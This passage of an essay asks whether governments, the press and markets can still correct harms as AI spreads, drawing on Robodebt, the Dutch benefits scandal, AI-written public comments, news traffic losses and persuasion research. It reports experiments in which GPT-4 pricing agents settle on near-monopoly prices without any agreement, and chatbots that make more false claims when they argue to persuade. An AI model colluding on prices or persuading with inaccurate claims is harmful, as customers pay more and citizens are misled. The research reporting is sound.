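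Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging didn't fit the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other claimants couldn't rely on his reasoning. When a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, sued in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, the agency dropped her debt and the case ended without a ruling. The government conceded that such debts were unlawful only after a second Legal Aid client, Deanna Amato, sued. The concession came in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's decision.

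Lawyers had noticed the error and a tribunal had ruled on it, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme did so. Each successful appeal cancelled one debt, but the software kept running. Automation did make correction easier in one respect. The agency had applied the same formula to everyone, so once it admitted that the formula was wrong, it could find most of the victims in its own records. If hundreds of caseworkers had each made different mistakes, it would have had to reopen the files one by one.

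### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and an official reviewed the riskiest ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated a foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that the official received no explanation of the score. The official therefore couldn't tell whether the model had flagged an application for a missing form or for the applicant's nationality.

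Software helped choose the victims, but most of the harm came from a repayment rule that people had made and upheld. Parents who couldn't document a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The tax authority read the law this way, and the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, agreed until October 2019. The government has since recognised well over 30,000 parents as victims.

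Here, too, an insider warned early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that it had wronged a group of parents, some of whom had lost their benefits in 2014, and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. The National Ombudsman criticised the same case that August. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later.

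Courts, reporters, legislators and an ombudsman made both governments back down, so the scandals can reasonably be called examples of adaptation. But the governments backed down years after insiders had seen the problem, and nearly all the pressure came from outside the offices that had automated their work. Neither case is good evidence about current AI. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a modern language model might have detected from the payslips that the average was wrong. The scandals are better evidence of how slowly a government corrects a scheme that brings in money from people who can't easily fight back.

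### Where automation has helped

The US Social Security Administration uses a statistical model to pick out disability claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can deal with them first. In 2007, after a trial in New England, the agency reported that it decided these claims in 11 days on average, when ordinary claims took months. No one loses a benefit because of the model's score alone. An examiner will see the weakness if the model picks a weak claim, and an applicant whose strong claim is missed waits in the ordinary queue.

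The same agency has software called Insight, which reads draft decisions on disability appeals and flags possible mistakes, such as findings that contradict each other. Glaze, Ho and colleagues describe it in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (2021). A tool like this adds a check without removing the existing ones.

Evidence about general-purpose assistants is weaker. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft's Copilot, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no clear evidence that the tool had raised productivity.

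In the two American examples, an official sees the software's mistake before it can hurt a claimant, whereas under Robodebt the claimant was usually the first to discover it.

### Parliaments and agencies today

Governments have adopted AI quickly. The US Government Accountability Office (2025) counted 1,110 uses at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

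About 88% of parliaments use AI too, according to preliminary data in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026). The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, published this summary after officials from 23 parliaments met in Rome in May. The figure covers any reported use, so it doesn't show how much of a parliament's work depends on AI.

The officials in Rome were most worried about undeclared AI use. Staff and members use tools their parliament hasn't approved, known as *shadow AI*, and some members buy them with their official allowances. Albin (2026) names shadow AI among the problems Germany's Bundestag needs to address. It can make errors harder to correct, because a clerk who finds a false statement in a briefing can't trace it if nobody recorded that a chatbot wrote the paragraph. According to the IPU summary, bans rarely work, because people turn to these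 tools when the official ones don't meet their needs. One parliament let staff connect their own tools to a system it had tested. Another had to find and test a new model at short notice because its supplier had switched off the old one.

At least one legislature has passed a law that AI wrote. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. ChatGPT added provisions he hadn't requested, including a 30-day deadline for the city to replace the meter. The council passed the ordinance unanimously, and Rosário didn't reveal ChatGPT's role until it had become law. The councillors could read the text before they voted, and it seems to have been reasonable. But because they didn't know a chatbot had written it, they had no reason to check for the mistakes chatbots make or to ask where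 the deadline came from.

Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires every institutional document to carry a colour-coded declaration of how far AI was involved, and nobody may cite a fully automated document as an official source. In *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, Rey (2026) compares this with Mark Egge's proposal, made at a conference of American state legislators, that the amount of human review should depend on the stakes. Egge's approach would save reviewers a lot of time, but somebody has to judge the stakes beforehand, and an agency might well have classed Robodebt's income averaging as routine.

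Few parliaments have settled who is accountable for mistakes made with AI. The IPU's full report, published in November 2026, draws on a survey of 118 chambers in 89 countries. According to Rey (2026) in *Governance, Data, Technology*, the report acknowledges that accountability for AI "remains largely unaddressed". Rey adds that the report mostly gives responsibility for AI to staff and does not address whether elected members should answer for how their parliament uses it. Voters can remove those members at an election, but they cannot remove parliamentary staff.

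### Twenty thousand emails

Agencies also make mistakes because outsiders mislead them. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air regulator for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 against rules that would have favoured electric heaters over gas ones. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most proposals attract fewer than ten comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation reprinted by Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. A public affairs consultant with ties to the gas industry had hired CiviClick.

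The agency's staff had been suspicious. One email thanked its executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. The fake share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from less than 2%, if everyone who stayed silent had really written in, to almost 99%, if none of them had. The agency said it couldn't draw a conclusion, and started to consider a more aggressive check and a secure website for comments. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state legislators called for an investigation.

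It isn't certain that AI wrote any of these emails. CiviClick's chief executive denies using it in this campaign, though he confirms that the company offers AI to personalise messages. The emails may not have decided the vote either. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court, and many people at the meeting complained about the cost. Fake comments were also a problem before chatbots. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in a 2017 dispute over internet rules were fake. AI makes the problem worse mainly by wording every message differently, since staff have often spotted fake campaigns by their repeated phrases.

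California's legislature responded with SB 1159. As of June 2026, the bill provided that an AI system is not a "person" with a right to comment at public meetings or request public records. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, and GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 1159* (2026) records the governor's approval on 30 September. Two civil-liberties groups had objected that the bill hindered public participation and did little about fraud, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). They had a point, because the South Coast emails arrived under human names, and someone who forges a name won't admit that software wrote the letter. The committee proposed amendments that would make it unlawful to pretend that a real person had taken part, and would protect people who use AI to write their own comments.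 That seems the right distinction, because a disabled resident who dictates her objection to a chatbot is still telling the board what she thinks.

By then, 15 months had passed since the South Coast vote. The agency had sent the rejected rules back to a committee, and in the months after the story broke it had set no date to reconsider them.

### Rules that the next government inherits

In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) is more concerned with harm that official checks would approve than with lawbreaking like that of Robodebt's designers. Peterson starts with a well-meaning government whose agencies can't simply act on a language model's output, because the model is uncertain and its reasons may not stand up in court. The agencies therefore add a layer of review, with thresholds, standard reasons and records, which marks each proposed action "pass" or "flag". Auditors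 can then compare what officials did with what the law requires.

Human review becomes more rigid as an agency automates more of its work. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and has enough staff to review 20,000 by hand. It can refer 4% of the AI's cases to a person if AI handles half of the decisions, but only 2% if AI handles all of them. Unless the agency hires more staff, it has to treat a smaller share of cases as doubtful and settle the rest by fixed criteria.

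If an agency uses automated review to check whether its actions are lawful, an election may bring in leaders who want to use that agency against their opponents. The law plainly allows some actions and forbids others, but lawyers disagree about many in between. Without automated review, the leaders would need many officials to read the rules selectively, and any of them might refuse or call a reporter. With it, the leaders can submit a draft, see whether it passes, reword it and try again. Peterson calls the boundary between "pass" and "flag" the *alignment surface*. The more stable it is, the more easily the leaders can reuse a successful wording elsewhere. Each action then has a record showing that it passed review, which makes it harder for a court to find something to correct.

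Peterson turns this into a model. Let *N* be the number of places where decisions go through the review, and *M* the number of versions the leaders can try at each. Let *ρ* be the chance that a version passes and could do serious damage, and *ψ* the chance that it stays in force long enough to matter. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*Q* = 1 − (1 − *ρψ*)ᴺᴹ.

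With figures made up for illustration, the model gives these results:

| Places (*N*) | Versions at each (*M*) | Passes and could do damage (*ρ*) | Stays in force (*ψ*) | At least one succeeds (*Q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 10 | 1% | 50% | 63% |
| 20 | 10 | 2% | 50% | 87% |
| 20 | 2 | 2% | 10% | 8% |

In the second row, AI review spreads to more decisions, and in the third, stable criteria make it easier to learn what passes. In the last row, the leaders can try only two versions, and courts reverse most abuses quickly. Those two safeguards bring the risk back below its original level, even though the review still covers all 20 places.

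Standard procedures also deter open lawbreaking, so Peterson doesn't conclude that they are bad. Suppose an agency with few rules has a 50% chance of open abuse and a 10% chance of hidden abuse. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 55%. Some standardisation might change the figures to 20% and 20%, which lowers the combined chance to 36%. If more standardisation cuts open abuse only to 15% but raises hidden abuse to 40%, the combined chance goes back up to 49%. Later governments may also find the system hard to undo, because everyday services will depend on it by then.

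The argument holds only if the AI does more than advise, there is plenty of disputed law to exploit, and leaders can see the results of the review and try again quickly. The last condition is easiest to meet when the same people control both the review and the action. Peterson accepts that clear rules could reduce the amount of disputed law fast enough to cancel the effect. The paper offers predictions instead of data. For example, after a change of government, actions that pass review but provoke public dispute should be more common where automated review is broader.

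People have long exploited written rules, such as tax law, and Peterson agrees that procedures without AI can have the same weakness. AI extends this weakness to many more kinds of work.

### Keeping correction possible

Robodebt's victims had the most obvious safeguard, an appeal to a person, but they had no way to turn a successful appeal into a change in the rule. If the tribunal had published Carney's decision, and the law had required the government either to appeal or to stop averaging, the scheme might have ended in 2017. An agency should also have to prove a debt before collecting it, and to stop collecting while an appeal is pending. These rules would help people who don't have old payslips or are afraid to sue the government.

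Independent reviewers need to look beyond the people who complain, because many victims don't know they were wronged. Checking a random sample of decisions works well. If an error affects one decision in a hundred, a sample of 400 has about a 98% chance of including at least one example. To recognise the error, a reviewer has to work through the case from the original documents without the software's answer. The Dutch Council of State was independent and still upheld the harsh rule for years, so it helps to have several reviewers who don't answer to one another, such as an ombudsman and a parliamentary committee.

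Sampling only works while the agency or its auditor still has people who can do the job. The officials in Rome worried about this because AI is taking over the tasks from which junior parliamentary staff used to learn procedure. Experts also need some authority to get errors corrected. In both scandals, lawyers understood what was wrong, but their superiors carried on. A rule that automatically sent written legal warnings to an outside auditor would make them harder to suppress.

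Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests sorting uses of AI partly by how easily an agency could reverse a mistake. The paper has no original data, but the idea fits these cases. A council can cancel a parking permit that software wrongly approved, but a family that has lost its home over a false debt may never fully recover, even if it gets the money back. It therefore makes sense to let software approve simple claims and to leave decisions about refusals and debts to people.

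Peterson would add limits on how many drafts political leaders can put through a review, and would separate the people who run the review from those who carry out the policy. Auditors should still see everything, including the drafts that failed.

These arrangements use up part of the savings that governments hope to make by automating, so ministers will be tempted to skip them. Skipping them can cost more than it saves. Australia, for example, had to refund about A$751 million to people it should never have billed.

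## Can the press and the public still notice what is going wrong?

The managers of the Dutch tax authority ignored their own legal adviser, but reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws helped to force a parliamentary inquiry. When officials won't correct a mistake themselves, public pressure may make them. For that to happen, someone has to find the harm and report it, and enough people have to believe the report and turn their anger into a demand that a government or company could meet.

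AI can help or hinder each of these four steps. As an invented example, suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have. Then about 41% of harms lead to a demand. If AI lowered every step to 70%, only 24% would. If it instead raised the chance of finding a harm to 95%, lowered the chance of reporting it to 60%, and left the other two steps at 80%, the total would still drop to about 36%. Better tools for reporters therefore might not make up for a shortage of reporters.

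### Answers without clicks

News sites earn most of their money from advertising and subscriptions, and for two decades search engines have brought them many of the readers they need for both. In 2024 Google began putting AI Overviews, machine-written answers with links to their sources, above many search results. A reader who is satisfied with the answer has no reason to visit the site that paid for the reporting.

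In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen tested how Google's AI Overviews affect clicks, using more than 1,000 people who had installed a Chrome extension. The extension hid the overviews from a randomly chosen group. Over two weeks, an overview reduced clicks on ordinary links by 39.8% and increased searches that ended without a click by 34.5%. It didn't reduce clicks on sponsored links, which earn Google its money. People who saw overviews rated their searches no better than people who didn't. Links inside the overviews received only about 8% of all clicks, so a publisher gains few readers when Google cites its work.

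News is less exposed than this suggests. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days and received an overview for 13.7% of them. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries worded as questions, but much less often for politically sensitive topics. MediaPost's *Search Clicks Show Major Decrease As Traffic For Top Stories Grows* reports an analysis in which clicks from ordinary search results fell by 42% after Google expanded its overviews in May 2025. In the same analysis, publishers' traffic from breaking news roughly doubled between November 2024 and early 2026. The articles most at risk are probably explainers, reviews and advice. Losing readers for these could still harm investigations, because revenue from articles such as product reviews may help to pay for a newspaper's court reporting.

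Lost clicks don't prove that the public is worse off. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) makes this point about Wikipedia, where AI summaries cut visits to English articles by about 15%. Readers who get a good answer sooner benefit. The danger is that publishers may later stop paying for the work that the answers draw on.

### From traffic to jobs

Chartbeat, a company that measures publishers' traffic, found that page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Chatbots accounted for less than 1% of referrals. Yet Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that publishers' total page views fell by only 6% from 2024 to 2025, which is normal after an election year. According to Neowin's *AI Overviews are crushing small publishers*, small publishers lost 60% of their search referrals, compared with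 22% for publishers with more than 100,000 page views a day. The small publishers include many local papers, which are often the only ones watching a town council.

Later American figures look worse. *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that traffic to the ten biggest news sites fell by 32% between July 2024 and July 2026, and that CNN's visits from search fell by 61%. But in July 2024 a gunman shot Donald Trump and Joe Biden left the presidential race, so almost any later July would have been quieter.

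AI is also not the only cause of the damage to the press, so only part of that damage counts as reflexivity. In *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues that the number of people going straight to news sites has been falling for some time, and that publishers' troubles come partly from their audiences. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies digital media, traces the weakening of accountability journalism to a long decline in advertising revenue. In *Civic Information Architecture* (2026), he says the shift from search to AI, cuts to American public media and attacks from governments are all making the industry's problems worse.

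On 2 December 2026, Business Insider told its staff that it would cut about a quarter of them, having already cut 21% in May 2025. Its chief executive, Christian Baesler, wrote that search and social platforms were sending less reliable traffic and that "AI answers more and more questions directly" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*).

Business Insider is also adapting. It plans a premium subscription covering technology, media and finance, and wants its leading journalists to share the revenue they bring in. This may well save the company. But an outlet that depends on subscriptions has to cover what subscribers will pay for, and people whom a benefits office wrongly turns away are unlikely to subscribe.

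Other remedies depend on Google. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* that publishers' lawsuits over AI Overviews have stalled in court, though Google has begun testing payments. Britain's competition regulator has proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would bring many readers back, because Google could still answer their questions from someone else's articles. They also warn that licence fees could make publishers financially dependent on Google, much as many newspapers once depended on Western Union.

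AI answers do not have to take readers away from a news publisher, however. In the autumn of 2024 the *Washington Post* tested them in its own site search. It randomly gave 10,922 readers an AI answer that cited up to five of its articles, while another 26,639 saw ordinary results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) found that the AI answers spread readers' attention across more varied articles and increased how much news they read in common. Because the *Post* controlled the answers and kept the visitors, the result is better evidence of what a publisher can do with AI than of what a search engine will do.

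### Reporters with better tools

Two Chicago newsrooms, City Bureau and the Invisible Institute, investigated how police treated families who reported someone missing. Trina Reynolds-Tyler of the Invisible Institute used a machine-learning tool, which local volunteers had helped train, to find 54 allegations about missing-person cases in thousands of police misconduct records. Their series won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. The *New York Times* also used AI to search satellite images of southern Gaza for craters left by 2,000-pound bombs, and its journalists then checked the results by eye.

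In both projects, AI found a few important items in a mass of material that nobody had time to read. Today's models are far more capable, and a small newsroom can afford them. But they can only search what reporters can obtain, so they could not have searched the unpublished Robodebt appeals.

Somebody must also pay the reporter who makes the request, visits the families and answers the lawyers' letters. Local journalists interviewed for *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) worried about losing that funding, and one said AI was "partly taking away the media's livelihood". One suggested that newsrooms supply AI companies with reliable information for a fee. That could work for large publishers, but a paper with three reporters has little to bargain with.

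### Errors nobody else sees

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a test of how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

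In the spring of 2026, Xu and colleagues split Google's overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages Google cited for it. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims, and the researchers could not find another 7.0% in the text they could retrieve. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the combined 11% is not an error rate. The sites cited in the overviews were, on average, more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page. But citing credible sites did little to prevent unsupported claims, so Google can't solve the problem just by choosing better sources.

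When a newspaper prints a false story, rival editors and the person it has wronged can read it and object, but a chatbot's false statement in a private chat usually has only one reader. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of people who get news from chatbots trust it, and only 4% regularly click through to the original source.

For now, chatbots are a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets in early 2026 and found that 10% used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Tobitt notes in Press Gazette that the share had not changed in Britain or the United States. Distrust of the press may be the larger problem. In the same survey, trust in news fell to 37%, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015, as the University of Oxford reports. That is consistent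 with Hartzog and Silbey's fear that agreeable chatbots will make readers disregard reporters, but trust was falling before many people had used a chatbot.

### How well chatbots persuade

If reporters expose a harm, the company or government responsible will often dispute it. AI could make the denial more convincing.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured how much a chatbot can change political opinions. Its three experiments collected 76,977 responses from British adults. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, then rated their agreement again. When the model tried to persuade them, their opinions moved an average of 9.4 points more than those of a control group. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month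 later.

Tailoring arguments to each voter, which many people had feared would make AI persuasive, added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The most effective instruction in the *Science* experiments was to give people plenty of facts and evidence.

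Fact-checking rated 81% of the claims across all the conversations accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue with information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The models don't seem to have been persuasive because their claims were false. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly is persuasive, and it also makes more mistakes.

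Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with voters before real elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. About 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot moved them a couple of points towards its candidate on a 100-point scale. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was more than one would expect from a campaign video. The effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. Around a third of the shift lasted for weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The American effect was probably smaller because most people already had firm views about Trump. Many have no firm view about a new heating rule or a benefits office's software, so a chatbot might move them more on those subjects.

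### Against trained people

Newer experiments provide evidence about Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The researchers let the debaters choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. The gap narrowed but did not close after 43 of the debaters studied the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

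AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more.

Speed and length seem to explain much of AI's advantage in changing opinions. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost immediately, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters.

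None of this refutes the strict wording of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, because neither changing one's mind about a policy nor giving 21 pence to charity is acting against one's own interests. The prediction was also about teams of people with simple software, while the debaters worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text. But it was an example of their broader expectation that AI will far outdo people at few real-world tasks, and written persuasion now looks like one of those few. Anyone who wants to rely on the prediction needs a test in which AI argues for something that would plainly hurt the listener.

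Most worryingly for public information, participants couldn't tell when they were being misled. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied. More encouragingly, most of the persuasion wore off. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect.

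### The elections of 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly write that the predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. In the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues note that by 2026 campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters. They cite a company's account of its work in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election.

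This use of AI is real, but that doesn't mean it decides elections. Suppose a million people vote, and a campaign persuades 5% of them to have a long conversation with its chatbot. If the conversation wins over 2% of those people, the campaign gains 1,000 votes. If two-thirds of the effect fades before election day, it gains about 330. That could decide only a very close race, and the other side may have a chatbot too. The experiments also paid people to take part, and a typical conversation in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes, which most voters won't give a campaign.

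If people talk to a chatbot every day for other reasons and its maker lets it favour one side, nobody would have to lure them into a conversation, and a small effect could recur for months. The effect would also be hard to detect, because outsiders can't see private chats. Anyone investigating whether chatbots had influenced November's congressional elections would need records that the companies and campaigns hold.

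Voters have also had a chance to support candidates who use AI openly. *Synthetic political actors* describes several who offered to let a chatbot help them govern. Most did badly. AI Steve, for example, got 179 votes in an election for the British parliament. But Japan's Team Mirai, which grew out of a candidacy built around AI and digital democracy, won 11 seats in the House of Representatives in 2026 with more than 3.8 million votes. This is a much healthier sign than a chatbot that hides its purpose, because the party's members are people, and anyone who dislikes their use of AI can vote against them.

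### Talking people out of false beliefs

The same abilities can also help people see what is going wrong. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A language model then answered that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A chatbot doesn't have to be inaccurate to be persuasive. A fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims true.

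Few friends or journalists know enough about a person's favourite theory to answer it in such detail. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues also found that talking to AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did.

But in 2026 Costello and colleagues showed that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. A model's effect on beliefs therefore depends largely on what its owner and user want it to do. A government that denied a scandal could set up a patient, well-informed chatbot to argue that the reporters were wrong, and the research suggests that many people would struggle to notice if its facts were false.

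### A worried public

Americans still worry about AI. In October 2026 the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

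More than a billion people now use AI, and heavy exposure to it has not made the public complacent in America, where the leading AI companies are based. This counts against the most pessimistic version of the reflexivity objection, in which AI weakens the public's concern before anyone can act on it.

People come to worry about AI in general more easily than they learn of a particular harm, though. Films, news stories and warnings from AI companies' own leaders can make someone fear for human survival, but she wouldn't learn from them that software at the local benefits office is misapplying a rule. Telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast also requires no sacrifice. Pollsters would measure public demand better by asking what people would give up to slow AI down, or whether they would change their vote over it.

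The fake comments in Southern California led to a bill because the *Los Angeles Times* had traced the emails to a specific company and vote, which gave legislators a definite problem to fix. A legislator who reads that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast learns that a restriction might be popular, but not which one to choose, and the companies that spend heavily on politics will offer their own suggestions.

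## Who gains leverage over the people who make the rules?

Customers, like legislators, can discipline a company, as long as a rival will serve them for less. A market is an institution, as the law is. It has rules about contracts and honest dealing, and a shared expectation that sellers will compete. That expectation gives customers leverage over companies far larger than themselves. Pricing software can reduce that leverage without any seller breaking the law. The companies that build AI also have leverage over the people who could change the law.

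### High prices without an agreement

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in charge of prices at two imaginary firms selling similar products. Each unit costs a firm 1 to make. When one firm raises its price, some buyers switch to the other and some buy nothing. The equations for this market imply the following profits in a single round:

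| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. If two separate firms charged that price, either could bring in an extra 7.5 by cutting its own price to 1.66. If the market opened only once, they would end up at about 1.47, where neither gains by changing its price alone.

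But suppose the firms compete every day, and the second responds to a price cut by charging 1.47 from then on. The first firm gains 7.5 for one day and loses at least 11.4 on every later day. If each firm expects this response, both do better by keeping their price at 1.92, even without communicating. Their customers pay 31% more than they would under competition and buy about 23% less.

Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Managers can do it too, but they have to watch their rivals closely and respond quickly. Software can check a rival's prices all day, so a firm that cuts its price may have only minutes to profit before its rivals match the cut.

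Competition law has trouble with software that keeps prices high without an agreement, because the law mostly forbids agreements. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that both the main federal law and California's prohibit agreements to fix prices. A high price isn't illegal in itself, and for good reason, since a court can hardly order a shopkeeper to ignore the fact that her rival will match any price cut. This gap mattered less when sellers usually had to talk to keep prices high, because talking left witnesses and notes. Software that reaches the same prices by watching the market leaves no such evidence.

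### Two chatbots and a price war

In the main experiment, Fish and colleagues ran this market 42 times for 300 rounds each, with the language model GPT-4 setting both firms' prices. Each round, each agent received its own firm's sales and profits, both firms' recent prices, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't suggest colluding or reveal that the competitor was also software, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

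Prices settled above the competitive level anyway, and how far above depended on a few lines of the instructions. In half of the runs these lines repeated that profit mattered most, and in the other half they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The profit wording led to clearly higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

The agents' notes help explain why. Some contained plans to avoid a price war, so the researchers tested whether these plans affected prices. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence such as "avoid drastic price drops", and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to follow a competitor's price cuts and increases, which is how firms in a tacit cartel discourage each other from undercutting.

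Fish and colleagues report that the GPT-4 results also hold with the much newer GPT-5.2. Adding competitors seems to make a bigger difference than changing the model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices rose 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents and 36% with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning program kept prices near the competitive level. But Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when the two firms used different agents, so it isn't yet clear which combinations of agents protect customers.

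The danger is therefore greatest where customers have only two or three sellers to choose from, as on many airline routes. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI, but that doesn't show that the tools have raised fares in this way. An experiment with two firms and steady demand also leaves out much of what airlines deal with.

### What the law has caught so far

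The main legal fight over pricing software is about an older product, a program RealPage sold to landlords to recommend rents. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), landlords allegedly gave RealPage private data about their rents, discounts and vacancies, and RealPage allegedly used the data to suggest prices and pushed landlords to accept them automatically.

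ProPublica published an investigation of RealPage's rent-pricing software in October 2022, and renters sued within days. About four years later, a federal court approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million to them (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). One large landlord, LivCor, agreed to pay several states $7 million and stop using other landlords' private data to set rents. RealPage has also settled with the federal government, but a group of states is still pursuing claims against the company (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Washington DC has its own case, but a judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

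Legislatures in New York and California also acted. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, explains that New York's law covers rental housing, while California's applies to every market. Since January 2026, California has forbidden companies to use or distribute a *common pricing algorithm* as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. An algorithm is common if it has at least two users and draws on competitors' data.

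After the press noticed the problem with RealPage, courts and legislators responded within about four years. That was quick compared with the roughly 15 years Congress took to act against the electric utilities. But laws about agreements were easy to apply to RealPage, because the landlords all dealt with it and it allegedly pooled their confidential information.

Two shops that each told a chatbot to maximise profit would probably escape California's algorithmic pricing law. Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) cites legislative staff as saying that the law does not affect businesses using their own pricing software. Even if a court treated the shops' use of the same model as sharing an algorithm, someone would still have to show agreement or coercion. For that reason, Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms*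 suggests that the law may forbid little that was legal before.

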